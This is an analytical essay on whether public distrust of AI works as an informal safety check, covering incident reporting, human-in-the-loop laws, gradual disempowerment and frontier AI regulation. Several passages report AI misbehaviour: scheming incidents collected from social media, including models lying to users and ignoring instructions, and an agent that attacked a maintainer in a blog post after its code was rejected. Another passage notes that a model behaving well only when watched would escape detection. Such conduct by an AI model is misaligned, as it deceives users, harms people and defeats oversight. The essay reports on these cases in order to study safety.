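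They have built a form with six required fields that can send one report to many recipients, but have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports. In the formula, raising r increases the number of reports as much as raising c by the same factor. If checking fell from 5% to 0.5%, the developer would still get ten reports if one in ten people who recognised the fault reported it, instead of one in a hundred. Better reporting could make up for a loss of public wariness, at least for faults that users can recognise.

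How reports are handled also matters. Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must answer it, but Dai and colleagues know of no wider enforcement or legislation that has resulted. The national system for reporting vaccine side effects is used to look for patterns across reports. Individual doctors had noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, but it took an analysis of many reports to show that the extra risk appeared to be limited to younger men.

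AI has no widely used public equivalent. Its best-known incident databases rely mostly on the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the volunteer-supplied AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In the first database, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 (84%) of the 5,866 submissions. Most of them sent in articles they had read about incidents. Such a database records what journalists thought worth reporting, and only a small part of what users noticed.

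Some kinds of harm therefore hardly appear in incident databases. An incident is most likely to be included if it is sudden, dramatic and obviously AI's fault, and happens to an English speaker who complains loudly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce a single event that anyone can report. None of its incidents includes the child's own account. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Developers hold much fuller records of what their systems do, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't use records that companies keep private.

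The number of recorded incidents is also hard to interpret because, as Mengesha and colleagues note, it depends on how harmful AI is, how much people use it, and how readily they notice and report problems. If use of AI doubled while users checked half as often, the number of reports would stay about the same even though harm had doubled. AI could therefore appear safer than it is if the public stopped checking.

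### Whether distrust makes people check

The argument so far depends on the assumption that less trusting users check more. Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, partly supports this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that people sometimes follow a machine's bad advice and sometimes miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Sceptical users should be less likely to make either mistake.

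The most direct evidence is an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions. Participants also corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort. Since researchers can't easily assign attitudes at random, the link between attitude and correction might reflect something else about people who dislike AI, such as a more careful way of working.

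Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, found a similar link outside the laboratory. They collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 people. For each, participants said whether they had thought critically about the task, for instance by checking a fact or the tone of an email. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who had more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more.

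The study relies on self-reports, and people can't report errors they never noticed. Still, its result about self-confidence suggests that people check partly because they believe they could do the job themselves, which is different from believing that AI is bad. Participants also named obstacles that distrust doesn't remove, such as lack of time and not knowing enough about a subject to improve the answer. A wary accountant may catch a mistake in a tax calculation but be unable to judge the same chatbot's medical advice.

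People who doubt an AI's answer don't always check it, and those who check don't always find the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, distinguishes between doubting an answer, verifying it and relying on it, which researchers often conflate. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but only two examined doubt.

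The limited evidence suggests that general doubt has little effect. In one study, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no difference to how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general, but particular pieces of AI-written misinformation influenced them just as much as before. The second result counts against the view that public distrust protects people.

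Specific doubt worked better, as people caught more errors when they were told what kinds of case the system tended to get wrong. Sources also helped, probably because they made answers quicker to check, whereas explanations alone could make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. *Trusting the Tool* mentions that having people decide for themselves before they see the AI's suggestion also reduces over-reliance. A company or employer can do all of this without making anyone distrust AI.

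Even people who are looking for errors miss some. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), participants knew the purpose of the experiment and still failed to identify some of the errors in a chatbot's answers. Chatbots write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so a reader without independent knowledge has little means of telling them apart.

Distrust also leads people to reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice from an AI than to accept incorrect advice. Someone who rejects all advice will never follow a wrong suggestion, but they also won't have found any errors to report.

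### Leaving instead of complaining

People who dislike AI can stop using it, which is the most serious problem with treating sceptics as testers. Few customers in Gartner's survey were willing to give a chatbot a second chance after a bad experience. Those who give up may have learned something useful about the chatbot, but the company doesn't find out what it was just by seeing them leave.

When wary users leave, the share of reports lost can be much larger than the share of users lost. Suppose that a tenth of the 100,000 people who meet an error are wary and check 32% of the time, while the others check 2% of the time. On average 5% check, so with the same d and r as before the developer can expect ten reports. If all the wary users leave, the number of users who meet the error falls by 10%, to 90,000, and the expected number of reports falls by 64%, to 3.6.

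Watching for departing customers is a poor way for a company to find faults that people enjoy. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update tracked ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering model can do well on all of these. The people who exposed the flattery were still using ChatGPT and were annoyed enough to post about it.

Sceptical users help find errors when they keep using a system, check it where it is likely to fail, and report the failures. Polls don't measure whether people do this. Someone who tells a pollster that AI does more harm than good may never use a chatbot, while a programmer who is enthusiastic about AI may test every line of the code it writes. Younger Americans use chatbots often and are increasingly worried about AI, so they might make good testers, but nobody seems to have checked whether their worry makes them more careful.

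Many engaged sceptics also keep the errors they find to themselves. A lawyer who discovers that a chatbot has invented a court case will probably just delete it. Courts in several countries have punished lawyers for filing invented citations, according to Blanchard and colleagues, so deleting the case protects the lawyer, but it doesn't help the next person who asks the same question.

### Faults that users cannot see

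How much scepticism can achieve depends on what users can observe. Some faults, such as a cropped face, are visible to anyone who looks. Others take some work to find. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, a careful reader could have found the correct version elsewhere on the airline's website, though the tribunal still held the airline responsible. More checking uncovers more faults like these.

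Subtle bias is harder for sceptical users to find, because each decision can look reasonable on its own. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. A rejected applicant sees one refusal and can't tell whether a similar person in another postcode got the loan. Even if every applicant were suspicious, none could establish the bias without comparing results.

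Suspicion can still prompt people to make that comparison. Dai and colleagues describe FairFare, a project that collects ride-hailing drivers' pay data. Many drivers already believed that they were underpaid, and the pooled data supported this belief, helped them organise and influenced legislation. In another project, volunteers used a browser extension from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, to record YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. The results showed that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English, which no single viewer could have known.

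Concealed aims are the hardest problem for users to detect and the most relevant to catastrophic risk. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for scheming in AI conversations that people had posted on X. They identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction or lying to a user, in nearly 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose from 65 to 319, much faster than the number of posts discussing scheming. Conventional databases had largely missed such incidents.

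Ordinary users did impressive work here, though most of the incidents were minor or uncertain and none was catastrophic. An AI model scored each post from 0 to 9, and 516 of the 698 incidents received a 5, the lowest score that counted. The rise may also be partly due to the spread of AI agents, which can delete files or send messages, giving them more ways to misbehave visibly.

The highest-scoring incident was not well hidden. An AI agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software package, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer, who wrote about the episode himself. Users can post only the misbehaviour they see, so a collection of their posts leaves out any that was successfully concealed. If a model behaved well whenever a person might be watching, d would be close to zero, and it would make little difference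 whether 0.5% of users checked its answers or all of them did. A system that a company uses only internally has no public users to check it. In either case, the people who might find the fault are those who can examine the model itself or the full record of what it has done.

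## Reluctance to replace people in human roles

Reluctance to replace people might help even when AI works exactly as intended, whereas sceptical users can make AI safer only when it makes mistakes that someone can find. For example, a city that insists on human police officers keeps a force whose members can refuse an unlawful order. This reluctance matters most as a guard against gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence.

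### How people could lose influence without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People influence these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but also because the systems can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this second source of influence may matter more. It is also harder to notice, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

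In the American economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% of output is paid to workers. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work more cheaply, less money would go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

Culture depends on people too. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits how harmful beliefs can become. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read and watch.

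States depend on their citizens as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens tend to need them less and give them less say, and taxes on AI companies' profits could have the same effect elsewhere. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising, a check that automated forces would remove.

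This can happen without AI rebelling. A company automates to cut costs, a ministry automates to process claims faster, and each decision may be sensible by itself. The effects then spread from one system to another. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend the money lobbying against limits on it. If the government supports people who have lost their jobs, they have an income but rely on a state that no longer needs them.

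Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people grow richer but have less and less say in what happens, and an extreme one, in which AI outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Their argument rests on incentives, and there is little data yet to test it. They propose tracking measures such as AI's share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They leave open where the point of no return might lie.

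### What reluctance could protect

Reluctance to automate could interrupt this process at the point where people stop being needed. If parents pay for a human childminder when a robot would be cheaper, the childminder keeps an income, and with it some influence as a consumer and taxpayer. If voters insist on human officials, those officials can still use discretion when a rule produces an absurd result. If soldiers and police officers are human, a government still has to worry about whether they will obey.

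A wage alone gives workers limited protection, because they can be paid and still have little bargaining power. A strike by childminders causes real problems for parents who want a human childminder, but an employer who keeps workers only because the law forbids dismissing them may hardly notice a strike. Discretion and the power to refuse also matter only if the person actually makes the decision, or if nobody can act without that person's consent.

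Kulveit and colleagues' remedies include cultural norms that support human agency, rules requiring human oversight, and taxes on AI revenue that could subsidise human work. But they expect such limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps". Keeping people in roles that AI could fill better or more cheaply means giving up quality or savings, and the more companies lose this way, the more reason they have to evade the limits. If only one country adopts the limits, it may also fall behind the others.

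A stopgap could still be useful if people use the time to find a more lasting solution. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, and AI delegates that argue faithfully for the people they represent. They admit that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so it is hard to say how long a stopgap would have to last.

### Which jobs people want to keep human

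People may object to AI in a job because they think it would do the job badly, or because they think using it there would be wrong however well it performed. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate these objections in a working paper, *Performance or Principle*. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated ten occupations twice, once for AI as it was at the time and once for an imagined AI that outperformed people at a much lower cost.

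For 30% of the occupations, a majority of participants supported automation with the AI available at the time. That share rose to 58% when participants imagined AI doing the job better and more cheaply. For some jobs, including cashier and conveyor operator, acceptance of automation was already ahead of what AI could do.

Friis and Riley measured moral objections with seven questions. In one, described in the university seminar *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), participants rated how far they agreed that discovering AI in the job would feel like a betrayal. Each occupation's repugnance score was the average of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Friis and Riley called AI in an occupation morally repugnant if the whole 95% confidence interval around its score was above the midpoint of 4, and about 12% of occupations met that test. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?*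 (2026) lists some of the highest and lowest scores.

| Occupation | Repugnance score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Members of the clergy | 5.9 |
| Childminders and other childcare staff | 5.9 |
| Couples' and family therapists | 5.6 |
| Administrative law judges and similar officials | 5.6 |
| Athletes | 5.5 |
| Transport planners | 2.4 |
| Filing clerks | 2.2 |

The 12% is a rough figure because each occupation received only about 25 ratings, and some may have failed the test only because too few people rated them. It is also a share of occupations, not workers, and childcare employs far more people than many other occupations on the list. About 42% of occupations lacked majority support for automation even with the imagined AI, so in at least 30% of occupations people were unpersuaded without being clearly repelled, and opinion could shift in either direction.

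People may also be poor judges of how they would react to a machine they have never used. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most participants in two studies didn't oppose using AI, but that most of those who opposed it said their views would stay the same even if it proved beneficial. Their answers are good evidence that the objection is moral, but weaker evidence that it would last if AI therapists were cheap and popular for ten years.

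Moral objections also have several sources, some easier to remove than others. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable respondents found the uses. Better engineering can lower the risk and raise the benefit, and a law can make somebody accountable for the result, but a feeling that something is unnatural is much harder to change.

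The main problem for human influence is that, of the five occupations people most want to protect, only administrative law judges, fourth in the table, regularly exercise the power of the state. Clergy, childminders and therapists matter a great deal to the people they serve, but replacing them wouldn't by itself free a government from depending on its citizens. An administrative law judge might decide whether somebody keeps a disability benefit, so the public's moral objection and the argument about disempowerment both favour keeping humans in that job.

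People can also keep a job human while handing over much of the work. Academics and communications professionals told Downes and colleagues that they gave some tasks to generative AI and kept others for themselves. One academic would let AI produce the key points for a lecture but not the whole lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". Surveys that ask about whole occupations don't capture this division of tasks, and people can hand over many more tasks without anyone's job title changing.

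Workers' own wishes may not limit where AI is adopted either. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a survey of American workers, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings when asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work. The ten occupations where workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use of the chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. Ten occupations may be a small part of the workforce, so the low figure is not very surprising, but it is not evidence that AI spreads first to the work people most want automated.

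### Laws that require a human

American lawmakers have begun to write this reluctance into law. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026), an overview for the Social Science Research Council, describes a surge of state bills that require a "human in the loop", a person who takes some part in a decision that AI makes or influences. The bills differ greatly in how much that person has to do.

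Virginia's HB 1642, passed in 2025, is among the weakest such laws, preventing AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without some kind of "human involvement". Kentucky's SB 4, a public-sector law passed the same year, requires human review only for some uses, depending on factors such as the level of risk. Khan warns that even a cursory review can become an escape clause. Under some healthcare bills, a business no longer has to disclose that AI wrote a document once any human has reviewed it.

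In 2026 Washington State passed a law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. The law puts a qualified person where a mistake would do the most harm, and does not require review of approvals. How much it helps patients will depend on how long the physician spends on each denial.

Texas went further in 2025 with SB 815, which, according to Khan, prohibits the use of algorithms in denying healthcare benefits. An insurer can't comply with such a law by having a doctor sign a denial generated by software, because the software shouldn't be used for denials at all. But patients and insurers also lose any accuracy the software would have added. The law is close to the opposite of Lobel's proposed duty to automate.

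Other bills try to give workers real authority over the software. A California bill on critical infrastructure, SB 1011, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have barred companies from using performance targets that might push workers to accept the model's recommendations. Another California bill, SB 947, would require whoever reviews an algorithm's advice on hiring, firing or promotion to gather independent evidence about the worker.

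Liability also matters, because a person who oversees an AI system can end up blamed for its mistakes. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A nurse who could lose her licence for overriding the software, but not for following it, has a strong reason to follow it. California's AB 2575 would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm, but it might also give them less reason to question the system.

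Khan notes that some researchers dismiss the whole approach as "procedural theater". That seems too harsh for the stronger bills, which deal with workload, evidence and blame, and these largely determine whether a reviewer can disagree. But the bills are mostly meant to catch errors, keep the public's trust and protect workers, so any human influence over the state they preserve will be largely a by-product.

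### An official who only signs

An official can keep a job and lose the power that came with it. Suppose an agency handles 16,000 benefit claims a year. Eight officers decide 2,000 claims each and spend 45 minutes on each claim, or 1,500 hours per officer. The agency then buys software that recommends a decision on every claim. It keeps one officer, who must approve or overrule each recommendation.

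That officer has less than six minutes per claim. Reading one file in twenty as carefully as before takes 600 hours a year, which leaves about three and a half minutes for each of the others, enough to skim a summary and sign. If the officer overturns a tenth of the decisions in the carefully read files, that changes 80 claims a year, or one in 200. The officer keeps the same title, salary and legal right to overrule the machine, and the arrangement might well satisfy a law that requires only human involvement.

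Suppose a minister has the software altered so that it wrongly refuses 640 claimants. The eight officers would have read all 640 files, and any of them could have objected. The one who remains reads about 32 of the files and signs the other 608 refusals without reading them. An alert officer might notice a pattern in those 32 and report it, so the role still has some value. But the minister now has to persuade or replace one person instead of eight.

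These numbers are invented. A low rate of overruling doesn't prove that an officer has stopped thinking, because if the software were right 199 times in 200, an officer who read every file carefully would overrule it just as rarely. The agency could tell the difference by planting some wrong recommendations among the real ones. A careful officer would catch most of them, while the officer in the example would catch about one in twenty.

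More time would help, though people tend to rely too much on automated output even when they aren't rushed. Letting others see how often an official follows the machine might also help, but claimants would get worse decisions if officials overruled good advice to look independent. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers followed the recommendations less often, and did the job less well, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on AI. The evaluator's feedback could help them win a longer contract.

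Protecting the officers' jobs wouldn't necessarily protect the public. If a union agreement kept all eight on the payroll, they could each go on reading 2,000 files properly, or the agency could move seven to other duties and leave one to sign. Claimants benefit only if all eight keep reading, but then the software saves no money, and the agency has little reason to buy it unless it expects better decisions.

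Public reluctance also protects some workers more than others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and to employ a disproportionate number of White and female workers. A rule that reserves well-paid work for the people who already do it could be popular without giving everyone else more say in how the country runs. Officials' discretion isn't the same as public influence, since officials can use it to favour friends or punish people they dislike. A right to a hearing before somebody with the time and authority to change the result protects a claimant better.

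### Pressure from competitors

Even if better technology doesn't overcome customers' preference for people, that preference will protect fewer jobs as AI gets cheaper. Companies that keep their staff have to compete with those that automate. Suppose customers will pay 5% more for a service from a person. If automation cuts the cost of the service by 3%, a company that keeps its staff can survive. If automation cuts the cost by 30% and rivals lower their prices to match, the company loses all but its most committed customers. In call centres, employment has already fallen even though most customers want to be able to reach a person.

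Kulveit and colleagues expect that pressure to automate will build before AI can do the work. If people think AI will soon take over a profession, students have less reason to train for it and employers have less reason to teach it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more attractive.

Courts and benefits offices are less exposed to competition, because claimants can't take their business to a cheaper agency. A government could keep human adjudicators for decades if voters were willing to pay for them. It would still be tempted to replace them, and not only to save money. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if the government can control them, don't take bribes and don't challenge authority out of personal conviction. The public would clearly gain from officials who don't take bribes, but it would lose the restraint that human officials can place on a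 government in a crisis.

Armies face the most competition. A country whose soldiers can question orders may worry about a rival whose weapons react faster and never refuse. The power to refuse is most valuable in the security forces, where governments also have the strongest military reason to remove it. Public reluctance in one country can do little to prevent this unless its rivals accept similar limits. Kulveit and colleagues think any limits on AI's influence will depend on international coordination.

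### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for describing a society that barely resists its own decline. People have often organised against technologies that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the machine-breakers were.

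Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions. The EU's worker protections, for instance, might soften the shock. Attitudes may also split within each country. People who grow attached to AI companions or earn a living from AI could defend it, while people who feel it limits their freedom could turn against it.

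This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues say people can still intervene, but they say little about how people might organise, and they suggest that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. Disempowerment could also continue for a long time before unrest erupts. The history of resistance makes the gradual scenario less certain, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

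*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, puts the risk at roughly a tenth of the risk of an extreme concentration of power or of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also raises the possibility that people could deal with the problems as they emerge. Whether they could depends on how much influence they still have by then, since voters and workers whom nobody needs are in a weak position to demand changes.

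Even if this critic is right about the odds, some reluctance to replace people would still be valuable. A small group that wants to seize power needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and human ones may refuse. Keeping people in those roles, unlike keeping human therapists or athletes, therefore guards against the concentration of power, the risk the critic considers more likely.

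### When losing influence might be acceptable

Owning AI systems wouldn't guarantee that people stay influential without jobs. Rob Wiblin suggested to David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, that the profits would go to human owners, who would be richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud thought it was a great idea to try to set up such protections. But *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the English landed aristocracy, who owned far more than most people do today. They began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

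Matthew Barnett drew the opposite lesson from the aristocracy in a reply to Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Few people now regret the aristocrats' decline. Because the economy grew, individual aristocrats didn't necessarily end up worse off, and nearly everyone else gained. Barnett thinks people could likewise live well on legally protected property and trade with AIs, much as retirees live on their savings. AIs may also have interests that deserve moral weight, in which case it would be wrong to consider only what people lose.

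Another reader asked how laws would bind AIs far more capable than the people the laws protect, and whether chimpanzees could have used laws to keep humans out of their forests. The comparison with aristocrats is also imperfect, because they lost power to other humans, who needed the same food, air and land. And if AIs have no experiences or interests of their own, they could not gain as the commoners did. Barnett's argument therefore depends on the uncertain claims that AIs can benefit in a morally important sense and that they would respect people's property.

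A more modest argument is that people can delegate decisions without losing control of their lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that deferring to AI is not harmful in itself, but becomes harmful when it gives people a distorted picture of reality or leads them to judgments and actions that aren't authentically their own. For example, someone who follows a chatbot's good tax advice and gets the refund they wanted has lost nothing important.

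*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* applies a similar idea to society. It argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so an AI that reliably shared their aims might give them more effective control over events, and not handing decisions to it could be a grave mistake. At the benefits agency, handing decisions over would mean fewer wrongful refusals and faster payments, which most claimants would surely prefer to having a tired officer who can veto decisions.

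The strength of that argument depends on whether people can take the decisions back. Voters can reverse a bad choice within a few years if they can still have the software changed and the agency still has officers who know how to decide a claim. But if the agency stopped training officers a decade ago and only the supplier understands the software, voters may want human judges again after nobody qualified is left to appoint.

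## What is lost if distrust of AI judgment fades

While many claimants insist on dealing with a human officer, a government agency has a reason to keep officers and give them cases to decide. Once few people insist, the agency can stop training officers. Their insistence is an informal check on the use of AI, since it comes from people's habits and refusals and not from law, audit or contract. Because nobody set up this check, no one is responsible for replacing it if people come to trust AI's judgment.

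### What sceptics do for everyone else

A patient who is happy to have software read her scan may still want a radiologist's opinion if the result is frightening. She can get one partly because other patients kept asking for radiologists. She gives up little by switching to the software, and she has no reason to think about how her choice affects the next patient. If everyone reasons the same way, the hospital may stop employing radiologists to read scans, even if most patients would have paid something to keep them available.

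Refusals also keep people in practice. Suppose specialists train for 10 years and then work for 35, with their ages spread evenly, and hospitals stop taking trainees because software does the work well. For ten years the number of specialists stays the same, because people already in training continue to qualify, so the shortage isn't visible in staffing levels while the decision is still easy to reverse. If the hospitals then discover a serious fault in the software and start recruiting at once, the new trainees will need ten years to qualify, and nobody will replace the specialists who retire in that time. The workforce will fall by 29% (10 ÷ 35) and stay that low for another 25 years unless the hospitals train more people than they used to.

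Losing a skill is serious where software can fail in a way that only a skilled person would notice, or where somebody has to take over when it fails. Some other skills, such as operating a lift, can be lost with little harm.

Distrust also gives legislators a reason to act. A lawmaker who regulates a rich industry makes powerful enemies and needs voters who care about the result. Worried voters are plentiful at present, since most Americans think AI is developing too fast. But algorithm aversion seems to be fading, at least in experiments, so human alternatives to AI are at risk sooner than public support for regulation.

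### How a human option closes

Telephone customer service, where employment is already falling, shows how a human option can close.

A phone line has costs that don't depend on how many people use it, such as managers, software and enough staff to answer at quiet times. Suppose these come to $1 million a year, and each call adds $5. The average call then costs $6 at a million calls a year and $15 at 100,000. If the company won't pay more than $20 a call, it closes the line when calls fall below about 67,000 a year. Tens of thousands of people who still want to talk to a person lose the option all at once.

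Reopening the line takes more demand than keeping it open did. If hiring and training a new team adds the equivalent of another $1 million a year, the company needs about 133,000 calls a year to justify reopening, twice the level at which it closed the line. The company would also struggle to find out whether that demand exists, because it no longer receives calls. Customers can complain to the chatbot or switch to a competitor, but switching won't get them a phone line if competitors have closed theirs for the same reason.

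Complaints about closing a service work better before it closes. In March 2024 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, announced that its helpline for people who file their own tax returns would shut from April to September every year, and that callers should use its online services instead. It halted the plan the next day after an outcry, as many taxpayers still relied on the phone. If HMRC had waited until few people used the helpline, it might have met little resistance.

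Some human services could survive fading demand. A bank may keep advisers for its wealthiest customers long after it stops offering them to everyone else, but this doesn't help people who can't pay. Governments can also require a human option by law, as some American human-in-the-loop bills do for particular decisions. Complying with such a law is much cheaper while the staff are still there.

### When people ask AI about AI

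If people trust AI more because it has become more accurate, they usually benefit. But trust can also grow because failures become harder to see. People also increasingly ask AI systems for advice, including advice about whether to rely on AI. A manager might ask a chatbot whether to replace some of her staff with automated tools.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested whether such advice might favour humans or algorithms. In mid-2024 they asked eight language models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. They asked each model 100 times per task. Every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points, and the models tended to favour humans most on the same tasks as people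 had in an earlier survey.

When Bo and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026 with six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that preference for humans had disappeared. All six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would explain. However, the average ratings were nearly equal, and only GPT-5 gave the algorithm a statistically significant lead. Both results can hold if a model prefers the algorithm more often, but by smaller margins than when it prefers the human. The newer models still tended to prefer humans for subjective tasks.

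Bo and colleagues also adapted one of Dietvorst's betting experiments. They showed each model ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, together with what had actually happened, and asked it to bet $100 on one of them for the next prediction. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The coefficients of their statistical analysis imply roughly these chances of backing the better predictor on a typical task:

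| Better predictor | Smaller models, 2024 | Larger models, 2024 | Smaller models, 2026 | Larger models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 31% | 68% | 93% | 96% |
| The algorithm | 78% | 97% | 98% | over 99% |

In 2024 the smaller models usually backed a bad algorithm over a good human. By 2026 most of that bias had gone, and the remainder was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). So newer models judge well when they can see a track record, but a manager who asks a chatbot for advice often won't supply one. A general leaning towards algorithms could matter more in that case.

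It isn't clear how much this affects people. Bo and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone follows such advice, and a model that favours an algorithm may be right. The wording also matters, since the 2024 models trusted an "LLM agent" less than a plain "algorithm". AI companies have released newer models than the six in the rerun, and a preference that reversed in about 18 months could reverse again.

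Bo and colleagues can't say why it changed. They suggest that the models may reason better, or may have learned from text that is more favourable to AI. In the second case, public opinion and AI advice could reinforce each other, because people who trust AI more would write the text that trains the next models.

### Three state laws

Formal checks could partly replace informal ones such as public distrust. Three American states have passed laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

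| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with the main duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |

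California passed SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the law mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident, according to Kwon and Casper, while New York will allow 72 hours. New York also requires large developers to register, so its regulators will know whom the law covers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that fines for a first violation reach $1 million.

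An analysis for the California Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. According to another Assembly analysis, an earlier version required annual outside audits from 2030, a start date that gave the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature also acknowledged that smaller developers might one day pose significant catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass further laws.

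Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Earlier laws depend on documents that developers write about themselves, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out. The Illinois law's effects should reach beyond the state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard, since the big developers operate in all three states.

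The developer hires the auditor, however, and the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law. A company that wrote an unambitious safety framework and followed it might pass every year.

These laws also replace very little of what public distrust does now. They add a check on dangers inside AI companies, where almost none existed because customers' refusals hardly affected those dangers. They won't keep a phone line open or keep a radiologist in practice. The nearest formal substitutes for those effects are a legal right to human review, independent tests of AI products where people use them, and public money to train people in skills that employers no longer need every day.

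### What outside reviewers can establish

Anthropic has already let outsiders examine its account of its own risks. In August 2026 it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, citing recent incidents in which its models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported the old rating of "very low", but raised it to reflect uncertainty. Even very sceptical customers would have had little chance of noticing that the filters were off for those chats.

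METR reviewed the new rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Their main reason weakens as models become more capable. They also thought the company's evidence was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and weren't sure its methods would detect a higher risk.

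The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

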